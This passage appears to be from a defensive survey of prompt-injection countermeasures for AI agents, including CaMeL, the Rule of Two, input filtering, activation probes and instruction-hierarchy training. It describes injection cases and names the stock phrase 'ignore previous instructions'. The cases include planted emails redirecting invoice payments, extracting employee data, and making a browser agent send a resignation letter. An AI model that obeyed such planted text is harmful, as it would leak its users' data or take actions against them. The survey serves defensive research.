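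Some versions of the dual LLM pattern let the privileged model read the quarantined model's answers if they fit a strict format. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest this for a coding agent, which would see outside documentation only as a bare list of functions with names of at most 30 characters. Willison was not sure that this was safe and made up the name `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, which fits the limit but alludes to a command for deleting files.

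Code-then-execute extends plan-then-execute. The model writes a complete program from the user's request, which can include loops and conditions, and the program calls tools and quarantined models as it runs. A database assistant built this way passes its query results to more code instead of back to the model, so no model reads a hostile record. However, the model also cannot notice that the results do not answer the question and try another query. As with a simple plan, untrusted data can still alter the contents of an email, but not whether the program sends it.

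Context minimisation mainly defends against hostile text in the user's own prompt. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount, the system turns the request into a database query, deletes the customer's words from the context, and then has the model write a reply from the query results. The model can no longer respond to anything the query left out. In a chatbot that relays a doctor's diagnosis, a stronger version also deletes the model's summary of the symptoms, so the model can't use anything the patient said when it writes the reply. Text can still do harm before the system deletes it. If a chatbot highlights passages in medicine leaflets, a user might persuade it to skip the warnings about who should not take the drug.

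Four of these patterns turn an agent into something close to a pipeline. An action selector is much like a pipeline that sorts customer queries into branches, and map-reduce also has fixed stages. In plan then execute and code then execute, the model writes a new pipeline for each request and ordinary software runs it. A dual LLM system can remain an agent, because the privileged model may choose its next action after each step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Fides that works this way and hides tool results from the planner. Context minimisation only changes what stays in the context, so it fits both pipelines and agents.

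### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is the most developed form of code-then-execute. It adds rules about data to a fixed program. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and mentions that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model sees this request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

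```
notes    = find_file("last meeting notes")
address  = quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", notes)
name     = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
document = find_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program one step at a time. If the notes contain a planted command to email the payroll file as well, it has no effect, because nothing in the notes can add a line to the program. But the planted text could give a false address for Bob, or persuade the quarantined model to return one, and a plain dual LLM system would send the document there. Willison acknowledged this flaw in his design, which he had not known about.

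CaMeL handles the flaw with labels that the interpreter attaches to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL, describes two kinds of label. "Sources" record where a value came from, and "readers" record who may see it. Parts of one tool result can have different labels. The description of a calendar event counts as trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did, and its readers depend on who was invited. When the program computes one value from others, the new value inherits their labels, so in the example `address` has the same source label as the notes, whatever the quarantined model did with them.

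The labels make taint tracking workable again. The quarantined model's output is still tainted, but it goes into a named variable, and the model that decides what to do never reads the variable's contents.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call with a reason. A policy for email might require the recipient to be trusted or to already have permission to read the attachment. The email to Bob goes out if only the user can edit the meeting notes, but if other people can edit them, the system can stop and ask the user. A sandbox cannot make this distinction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a sandbox that permits outgoing mail also permits an injected prompt to send sensitive data in a plausible email.

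*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalises such labels mathematically and proves a noninterference theorem. Roughly, if two runs differ only in data that an observer should not be able to detect, the observer sees compatible results, except that one run might not finish. CaMeL's interpreter does not fully meet this standard. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to false and changes it to true if an email asks for haste. If the email does not, `urgent` can keep its trusted label even though its value depends on the email. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that their extension of CaMeL inherits this gap.

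### What CaMeL costs

Other teams have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and chat tasks that tests whether planted text can divert an agent. In *ToolFence* (2026), attacks on an undefended agent using the model Qwen3-max succeeded 21.2% of the time, and none succeeded against CaMeL. Without attacks, the undefended agent completed 66.3% of the tasks and CaMeL 43.1%. CaMeL took an average of 82 seconds per task, compared with six for the undefended agent. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks.

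Both works promote defences that compete with CaMeL, and a test can easily understate CaMeL's performance by accident. CaMeL's planner writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format, which AgentDojo does not provide by default. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's creators, added these descriptions, but CaMeL still lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks in industrial asset management, by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Better planners seem to lose less, so the loss may continue to shrink, although the trend was uneven.

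Most of the lost tasks failed because the program had committed to its steps too early. Sometimes the need for an extra action became clear only after a tool returned its result. In other cases, a tool could not find data for the requested dates, so it returned data for nearby dates, and the program carried on with the wrong figures.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so the downside they measured comes only from fixing the program in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the 97 AgentDojo tasks with the policies on, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49. Another 22 failed because the program did not do what the user wanted, and the policies blocked at least 17 more, all of them harmless. In a real product, many of these blocks would become requests for approval. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. This worries Willison, who still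 finds such rules hard to think through after two decades in application security.

The perfect score does not hold for every kind of attack either. In the *ToolFence* tests with Qwen3-max, CaMeL let through 12.3% of attacks in a benchmark that hides instructions in tool descriptions, which is unsurprising because CaMeL's planner reads and trusts those descriptions. It let through 35.2% in another benchmark, which spreads an attack over many records during a long task.

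It is unclear whether the strongest models still need this protection. On a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for groups of agents, attacks without CaMeL succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. On these figures alone, a developer using CaMeL would lose 13 points of completed tasks to prevent very few successful attacks. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero doesn't show immunity, since it may only reflect which attacks the benchmark contains. The case for CaMeL therefore rests on attacks that benchmarks leave out, and a low attack rate on a benchmark is weak evidence against it.

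### Improvements in 2026

Developers increasingly have one agent delegate work to others, and CaMeL's protection can fail when they do. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the text as untrusted, and it did not change their programs. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program that also sent the email.

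The fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts. The receiving agent's planner reads an instruction that cannot include anything from a tool, and the untrusted values travel separately with their labels. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and to zero with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

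CaMeLoT makes some of the policy checks before any tool runs. It tests the whole program against rules such as "never send money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source". If the program breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of the failure and can write another version. Checking the whole program also lets CaMeLoT enforce the order of steps, for instance by requiring a security assistant to get approval before it disconnects a computer. Some policies can only be checked while the program runs, because they depend on facts such as who can currently read a shared file. Nikolaou and colleagues could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies as checks made in advance.

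Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. This is hard because the agent normally looks at the screen before every step, and the screen may show an attacker's text. Their planner has to anticipate what might appear and write a branch for each possibility. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four in AgentDojo. About half of each program was contingency steps that never ran. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. An attacker could still influence which branch ran, for example with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. CaMeL's policies are little help against this, because a click has no fixed meaning for them to check.

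### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Few developers will build a custom interpreter, but they can apply two rules of thumb from 2025 using only a list of what an agent can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

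Users can assemble the trifecta without noticing. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to agents, encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers, and no supplier can see the whole combination. Sometimes one tool provides all three parts. GitHub's official connector could read private code and public issues, which anyone can write, and it could publish changes where an attacker would see them.

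The trifecta addresses data theft, but an agent can also lose money without leaking anything, for example by paying a false invoice. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. It recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties within a single session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must not act without supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

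Meta describes three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no sensitive data, or read all mail but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. It might start by browsing the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

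Both rules depend on the developer classifying the agent's powers correctly. A developer can easily overlook a provider's error messages, as in the Alibaba Cloud case, or an image address, as in EchoLeak. Meta's example of a travel assistant accounts for the image problem by letting the assistant open only web addresses that trusted sources return, not ones it constructs itself.

A more serious objection is that the rules forbid much of what people want agents to do. An email assistant, for example, has to read strangers' messages, know its user's business and send replies. The blog post *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* counts invoices and customer records as private data, and customers' emails and suppliers' documents as untrusted inputs. By that definition, a large share of ordinary office work already has two of the three ingredients. Meta concedes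 that some uses in high demand will be hard to fit into its rule, such as background tasks with nobody available to approve them.

The patterns partly answer this objection. The rules of thumb apply to an agent as a whole, whereas a dual LLM system divides the agent's powers among its parts. CaMeL can have all three ingredients of the trifecta, but the model that reads a stranger's email cannot call a tool. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant would lose little by planning in advance, because untrusted text should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. For example, telling regular collaborators about a holiday requires the same steps whatever their emails contain.

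Dual LLM designs fail when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, which Foerster and colleagues regard as a fundamental limitation. If the user asks the agent to follow the installation steps on a web page, or to take whatever action today's emails require, no planner can write the program without reading the untrusted text. The developer then has to narrow the task or rely on weaker defences.

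The invoice agent can avoid this problem with code-then-execute, if the company describes the job more precisely than "handle today's supplier mail". The privileged model writes a program that goes through the company's list of unpaid orders. For each order, the program finds the supplier's latest message and has a quarantined model return the invoice total as a number. If the total matches the order, the program pays the amount on the order to the account in the company's supplier register, which only staff can edit. If it doesn't match, the program sends a standard query to the address in the register. A policy on the payment tool rejects any account or amount whose label names an email as a source. The attacker's passage about a new bank account can no longer redirect the money, and neither can a false account number printed in the usual place, as in ordinary invoice fraud. A hostile message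 could still make the quarantined model report a matching total, which might release a payment before the goods arrive, but the money would go to the real supplier. The agent can no longer investigate a discrepancy that nobody anticipated, and a supplier that really has changed banks must wait for staff to update the register.

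## Clean, mark and screen what the model reads

A company that already runs an invoice agent may not want to rebuild it around a fixed program. It can instead add a step that changes the text between the source and the model, which can stop some attacks before the model reads them. This step suits both pipelines and agents, and the developer does not have to retrain anything or remove any of the system's tools.

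The case for cleaning and screening input is strongest against low-effort attacks, which seem to be common on the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", checked the matches, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages. When they added cases from two other search services, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total. The most common one told the model to return random numbers. About 70% of the injections were in text that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata, so a filter that dropped such text would remove most of them. The search could find only injections that used a phrase on its list, so it probably overstates how repetitive attacks are, but many people are clearly reusing the same few templates.

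Developers can handle untrusted text in three ways that people often confuse. Strict conversion replaces the text with values of an allowed type, such as a number, a date or one of five categories. Marking leaves the text in place and shows the model which part is data. Detection classifies the text as an injection or ordinary content, and the system then blocks or further examines anything flagged.

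### Strict conversion

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) added strict conversion to the dual LLM pattern. The quarantined model can pass only four kinds of value to the privileged one: whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false answers, and choices from a list the developer wrote. In their shopping agent, the quarantined model gives each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median scores and the number of reviews. In their calendar agent, the quarantined model turns an email thread into a list of time slots.

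This gives a firm guarantee because the developer decides what values are possible before the attacker writes anything. A score of 7 cannot contain an instruction for the shopping agent to leave the page, whatever the review contained and whichever model read it. Marking and detection do not offer this guarantee, since both depend on how a model or classifier responds to the attacker's wording, and nobody can test every wording. Jacob and colleagues also cap the length of lists, because a long enough series of numbers could encode a sentence.

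None of the tested attacks succeeded against the agents that used conversion. Without it, attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time against the shopping agent, 63.0% against the calendar agent and 98.9% against an agent that fixes software bugs. The shopping and calendar agents completed about as many tasks as before. The bug-fixing agent's success rate fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, because it had to work from bug categories, file numbers and line numbers instead of reading the bug report.

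The guarantee covers only the form of a value, so a hostile review can still cause the quarantined model to return a 10. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their definition of prompt injection. Taking the median limits the effect of one false review on the shopping agent, but the invoice pipeline relies on a single document, so a median can't protect it.

In that pipeline, strict conversion would require the payee to be on the company's list of suppliers, the amount to be a number below some limit, and the account number to have the right number of digits. The free-text comment, which might have carried the attacker's words to a second model, would become one of a few categories, such as "total does not match". No later step could then receive the attacker's passage. The money could still go to the attacker, because the attacker's account is real and its number would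 pass every format check. Only comparing the account number with the supplier register would catch the fraud.

Developers can also lose the guarantee by accident, for example when a schema fixes the names of the fields but includes a "notes" field that accepts any sentence. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety in building agents* recommends fixed schemas and lists of allowed values between the steps of a workflow, but warns that these reduce the risk without removing it.

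### Parsing tool results

An agent often needs information that does not fit a number or a short list. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, proposed a looser kind of conversion in January 2026. They observed that tools often return more than the agent needs. An agent that wants only an email address might look up a contact and also receive a phone number, a description and some comments, any of which could contain an injection. Their main module, ParseData, works as follows:

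1. When the agent decides to call a tool, the system asks a language model what data it expects back, what format the data should have, and what limits the values should meet. For example, an age should be between 0 and 120.
2. The tool runs and returns its result.
3. The language model extracts the smallest set of data that fits its earlier answers.
4. The agent receives this extract and never sees the rest.

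This does not help when the agent needs a long passage, such as an email the user wants summarised. A second module, CheckTool, shows the passage to a language model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the system either returns an error or asks the model to delete whatever prompted the call. Otherwise, the passage goes through.

Yu and colleagues tested the two modules together on AgentDojo. The table gives the results for the same tasks without an attack and under the most effective of their three attacks, which introduces the attacker's command as an important message.

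| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, both modules | Harmless tasks completed, undefended | Harmless tasks completed, both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

The attack rates are very low, but the number of tasks Qwen3-32B completed fell by almost half. Much of this loss came from CheckTool, which wrongly flagged ordinary data as a trigger and deleted it. With ParseData alone, Qwen3-32B completed 63.9% of harmless tasks, or 72.2% if the parser could also read the conversation so far. The three attacks then succeeded about 1% of the time on average. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 70B, did worse when the parser had the whole conversation, so the best setup depends on the model.

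Parsing resembles strict conversion, but it provides no guarantee, because the expected format may be free text and the model that extracts the data has read the hostile result. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that, as with strict conversion, a false but well-formed email address, like the one for Bob in the CaMeL example, would pass through.

### Marking

In 2024, Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft introduced a family of marking methods called spotlighting. *RAISED* (2026) describes the simplest version. The developer writes in the system prompt that tool outputs will appear between « and », and that the model must not follow instructions between these symbols. Code then wraps every tool result in them.

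An attacker who knows the symbols can type them too, making the data appear to end early. *No More, No Less* (2026), which tests command-line agents, therefore uses random twelve-character markers and draws new ones for each trial. Two other versions of spotlighting change the text itself. Datamarking repeats a special character throughout it, and encoding converts it to base64, a code that makes the words unrecognisable to a casual reader.

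Marking needs no extra model call, but its benefit varied across later tests. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) converted three ordinary agent benchmarks into tests of prompt injection. Spotlighting lowered attack success from 50.0% to 25.0% on personal-assistant tasks and from 45.9% to 20.0% in customer service, but only from 44.4% to 37.8% on command-line work. The share of harmless tasks that the agents completed fell by two to four percentage points. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, spotlighting reduced the success of the strongest attack by three to nine points. In the simulated bank that Zhu and colleagues used, it did not help, and attack success against the model Qwen3-14B rose from 81.9% to 88.7%.

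These differences make sense if marking depends on how well the model obeys the rule about the markers. The role probes had already shown that a text's style can affect a model more than the markers around it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to show that, for any way of marking text, one can define a worst-case model that obeys the marked text anyway. Real models may behave much better, but the marking itself does not ensure it.

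Marking can also conflict with cleaning. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise web pages that contained injections. When the page arrived as plain text, the smaller models followed the injections up to 8% of the time. When the page kept its original structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. A developer who converts web pages to plain text without removing hidden passages may therefore remove cues that were helping the model ignore those passages.

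### Detectors and false alarms

A detector can be a list of forbidden phrases, a small classifier trained on examples, or a language model prompted to judge whether text contains an injection. All of them will miss some injections and flag some harmless text. When injections are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose a system reads one million documents, of which 100 contain injections. Its detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It therefore catches 95 injections and misses 5, but also flags 9,999 harmless documents. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are real, or just under 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in 10,000.

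Measured rates of injection vary widely. The web survey by Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages per million, although its phrase search must have missed some. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found hidden injections in about 1% of nearly 200,000 CVs. At that rate, about half of the same detector's alarms would be real. To judge a detector by its error rates, a developer therefore also needs to estimate how common attacks are in the particular product.

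The consequences of a false alarm matter too. If each alarm blocks a document, the detector can make an agent useless. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a small trained classifier cut the attack rate on Qwen3-32B from 29.8% to 6.3%, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 83.5% to 37.1%. If an alarm only sends the document to a slower, more careful check, the same error rate may be acceptable. At one second each, the 10,094 checks in the example would take less than three hours of computing time.

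A detector that looks for instructions can also miss hidden text that contains none. More than 90% of the hidden passages in the CVs were of this kind. They listed skills or invented experience to influence software that matches candidates to jobs. Zhang and colleagues' two detectors look for signs of hiding instead. One finds text that is tiny or nearly the colour of the page, then uses a language model to assess whether the hiding looks deliberate. The other compares an image of the page with the text that software extracts from it. Both outperformed general-purpose detectors, and the recruitment company hireEZ now uses them.

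Such methods do nothing about visible hostile text, and even hidden text can get past a set of filters. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) hid attacks in artificial CVs using nine techniques, with both known attack phrases and paraphrases meant to avoid the filter. With every filter on but nothing else to separate the CV from the instructions, 16.7% of attacks still changed the screening outcome.

### Reading the model's activations

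Some recent detectors, called probes, use the internal activations of the model that is reading the text. Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products. The detector takes the activations at one point in the model as a list of numbers, *h*, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) gives the formula as *p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. This takes little extra compute because the model has already computed *h*, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model do not usually have.

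Zhu and colleagues built such a probe for their simulated bank. They recorded activations from runs that an injection had hijacked and runs that had stayed on course, trained a classifier on each layer of the model, and kept the best one. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless cases, the probe caught between 86% and 100% of hijacked ones, depending on the model. It usually worked better on activations recorded as the agent read the tool result than on those recorded as it committed to its next call (97% against 53% for Qwen3-14B). A 5% false positive rate is high for routine use, since it would produce about 50,000 false alarms in the example of a million documents.

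A probe may also score well by relying on the wrong cues. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined a standard test of probes, which compares moments when an agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same runs. They trained a simple classifier on seven numbers that described only the position in the conversation and the length of the text, without access to the words or the model's activations. It achieved an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), close to the score of real probes.

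Kale and Vishwanath then tried harder comparisons on six open models. For each attack they made a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike", a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. At the default threshold, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes. After they added such cases to the training data and changed the type of classifier, the rates fell to 17% and 11%. With a stricter threshold, the new probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard one. Most of that gain came from the new classifier rather than the added training data.

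The improved probe was less dependable in applications that were not in its training data. It still raised few false alarms there, but at the default threshold it flagged only 58% of attacks that had no special formatting. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who try to fool the probe. Their criticism may not apply fully to the probe by Zhu and colleagues, who compared different kinds of runs, but a high score alone cannot show whether it does. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) gives the same warning, based on a case study of one model that works from screenshots.

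It is also unclear what these detectors should detect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five methods on two models, with 2,000 attacks on each. The probe from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* came first on one model and last on the other. A method called PIShield was much better at recognising failed attacks than successful ones. On the model Qwen3.6, it scored 0.90 for failed attacks and 0.64 for successful ones. Such a detector would score well on a test that counted every injection equally, even if it mostly caught injections that the model was going to ignore.

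### Attacks that read like ordinary requests

A more basic objection is that some injections are hard to recognise. OpenAI argued in March 2026 that "AI firewalls", which classify incoming text before the agent reads it, do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because these resemble social engineering. Outside researchers reported one example in 2025, an email that appears to follow up on a meeting about restructuring. It lists plausible tasks, then states that the recipient's assistant has full authorisation to retrieve an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new employee process.

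A reader who does not know whether the company has such a system would find nothing obviously false in this email. OpenAI therefore compares detecting these attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The ReLeak emails also fit this description, since they presented their requests as routine business requirements.

Part of the missing context is who has the authority to decide what. Wang and colleagues had to settle this when they built *MetaPI*, so that their tests would not count ordinary data as attacks. A job candidate may describe their own skills in a CV, but may not announce that the personnel department has approved them. A supplier may set the amount on its own bill, but an unrelated email may not change it. The same sentence can be legitimate in one document and an attack in another. Developers can tell a detector who sent the text and what the user asked for,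 which should help it spot commands unrelated to the task. This will help less with a false claim about something the sender would normally mention, such as a supplier's new bank details.

Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker still. David C advises developers to be wary of them because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Such lists also flag harmless text. In the main part of the web survey by Khodayari and colleagues, fewer than half of the phrase matches were injections. The others included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection.

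Partial filters can still be worth having because they make successful attacks take more work. Anyone can paste a familiar line into a thousand web pages, but the restructuring email takes some knowledge of how offices work, and a convincing version for a particular company takes research. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to get an attack right, and recommends logging failed tool calls so that defenders can notice the early ones. Blocked documents could also reveal early attempts. OpenAI's developer guide describes its built-in filters as "not foolproof" but "an effective first wave of protection". The argument for partial filters is strongest for a system that reads many pages from strangers, where most attacks are likely to be copies. It is weaker for the invoice agent, since one successful payment could make extensive research worthwhile for an attacker.

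## Train the model to ignore instructions in data

Cleaning and screening don't change the model, so it may still follow any malicious instructions they miss. A company that trains its own models can try to train them to follow instructions only from the developer and the user. If this worked, every pipeline and agent built on those models would become safer without being redesigned.

Such a model would also lose very little flexibility. CaMeL's fixed programs fail when something unexpected happens during a task, and detectors and parsers can discard text that the agent needed. A well-trained model could read a supplier's whole email, notice that the totals differ and change its plan, while ignoring a sentence that told it to forward the company's files.

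The defence adds no overhead when the model runs, and it can also work on tasks the training didn't cover. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained models on general instruction-following examples and found that they also resisted injections better when calling tools and browsing the web. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) say their results challenge the view that "you cannot rely on the model to be secure".

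### Ranking instructions by who gave them

The OpenAI paper *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) proposes that models rank instructions by source, with the system prompt first, then the user, then tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits the higher-ranked ones. If the system prompt sets up a car sales bot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should comply. If the user tells it to sell a car for $1, it should ignore the request, or refuse if it cannot otherwise continue.

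The researchers made training examples with compatible instructions and with conflicting ones. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. To produce injections for web browsing, they trained a second model to plant text in search results that would mislead the first.

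The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 63% more robust, depending on the test. Although the training examples covered only browsing, the training also helped against injections in the results of other tools. The model became more likely to refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" simplifies its ranking of instructions for web pages and tool results by training the model to ignore every instruction in them. This suits the pipeline that extracts three values from invoices, because nothing in an invoice should change how the model extracts them. It suits an agent less well if the user wants it to follow the installation steps on a web page, so the training can make the agent less flexible.

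OpenAI's newer version uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-Mini simple rules that ordinary code could check, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacking model wrote a message that conflicted with the rule, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and used the result to revise it. Training then rewarded GPT-5-Mini for following the rule.

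A model can score well on such tasks by refusing everything. To prevent this, the researchers added harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. Without these requests, the model's average helpfulness score on safety tests was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness on OpenAI's internal set of fixed injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. These human tests used the same types of task as the training, so they are weaker evidence about agents. The training also made ordinary chat slightly worse.

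### Preference training

Researchers outside OpenAI have developed a method that compares good answers with hijacked ones. Suppose the developer's instruction is to write a Python function for a task, and the data reads "Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist?" The good answer is a function that tests for primes, and the hijacked answer is about dinosaurs. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trained models on many such pairs by minimising this quantity:

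loss = −log σ(*β* × [log(*p*(good) / *p*₀(good)) − log(*p*(bad) / *p*₀(bad))])

Here *p* is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, *p*₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, *β* is a constant, and σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the hijacked one less likely, compared with the original model.

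An earlier method, StruQ, trained the model only on the good answers. That works for a classifier with a few possible outputs, because raising the probability of the right one lowers the others. A language model has so many possible outputs that a good answer can become more likely while the hijacked one stays likely. In the SecAlign tests, an attack optimised by computer succeeded against StruQ more than half the time. Against SecAlign, such attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time in most cases, and no handwritten attack succeeded.

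Later tests on agents exposed a serious flaw in SecAlign. Its training examples always put the injection at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent with a detailed system prompt, the last instruction may be the user's request. When one model trained this way was asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty answer.

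Meta-SecAlign puts about half the injections at the beginning of the data. It also takes its good and bad answers from the model being trained instead of an older one, so that training does not change the model's style unnecessarily. With only one of these changes, Llama 3.3 70B completed 15.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. With both, it completed 84.5%, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% before this training.

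Another weakness is that preference training scores each answer as a whole. A model might explain biodiversity, as the user asked, then add a sentence about winter because of an instruction in the data. Most of that answer is good, and the training signal doesn't show which part is bad. SecOPD therefore scores every token. The model writes an answer with the injection present. A frozen copy of the original model, given the same input without the injection, is then used to calculate how likely each token is. Training discourages tokens that are less likely under the frozen copy, such as those in the sentence about winter.

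Peng and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-27B using PISmith, a tool that trains a separate attacking model for each target. Given ten tries per example, PISmith succeeded on 97.9% of examples against the original model, 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD. On AgentDojo, the SecOPD model completed 90.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 92.8% for the original. The PISmith test used text tasks without tools, so the 9.0% may not apply to agents. SecOPD also teaches the model to reason as if the injection were absent, which could remove evidence that a monitor would use.

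Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* that earlier methods mostly teach models to match known attack patterns. They instead trained an agent on its own mistakes. They recorded what the agent did when it read injections, had a stronger model explain why the correct action was better, and trained the agent on the explanation and the correct action. A trained attacker then succeeded less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 60% against Meta-SecAlign.

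### Automated attackers and the Atlas browser

A model can learn only from the attacks in its training, so developers also build systems to find new ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one for the agent in its Atlas web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. This model can send a draft attack to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the browser agent would reason and act in response. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times before committing to it. Outsiders cannot see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes this access will help it find weaknesses first.

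In one attack OpenAI found, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025. OpenAI also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

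### More attacks, weaker defence

This kind of training assumes that an attacker who finds more successful attacks will produce a stronger defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both tools attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on the same 560 agent tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

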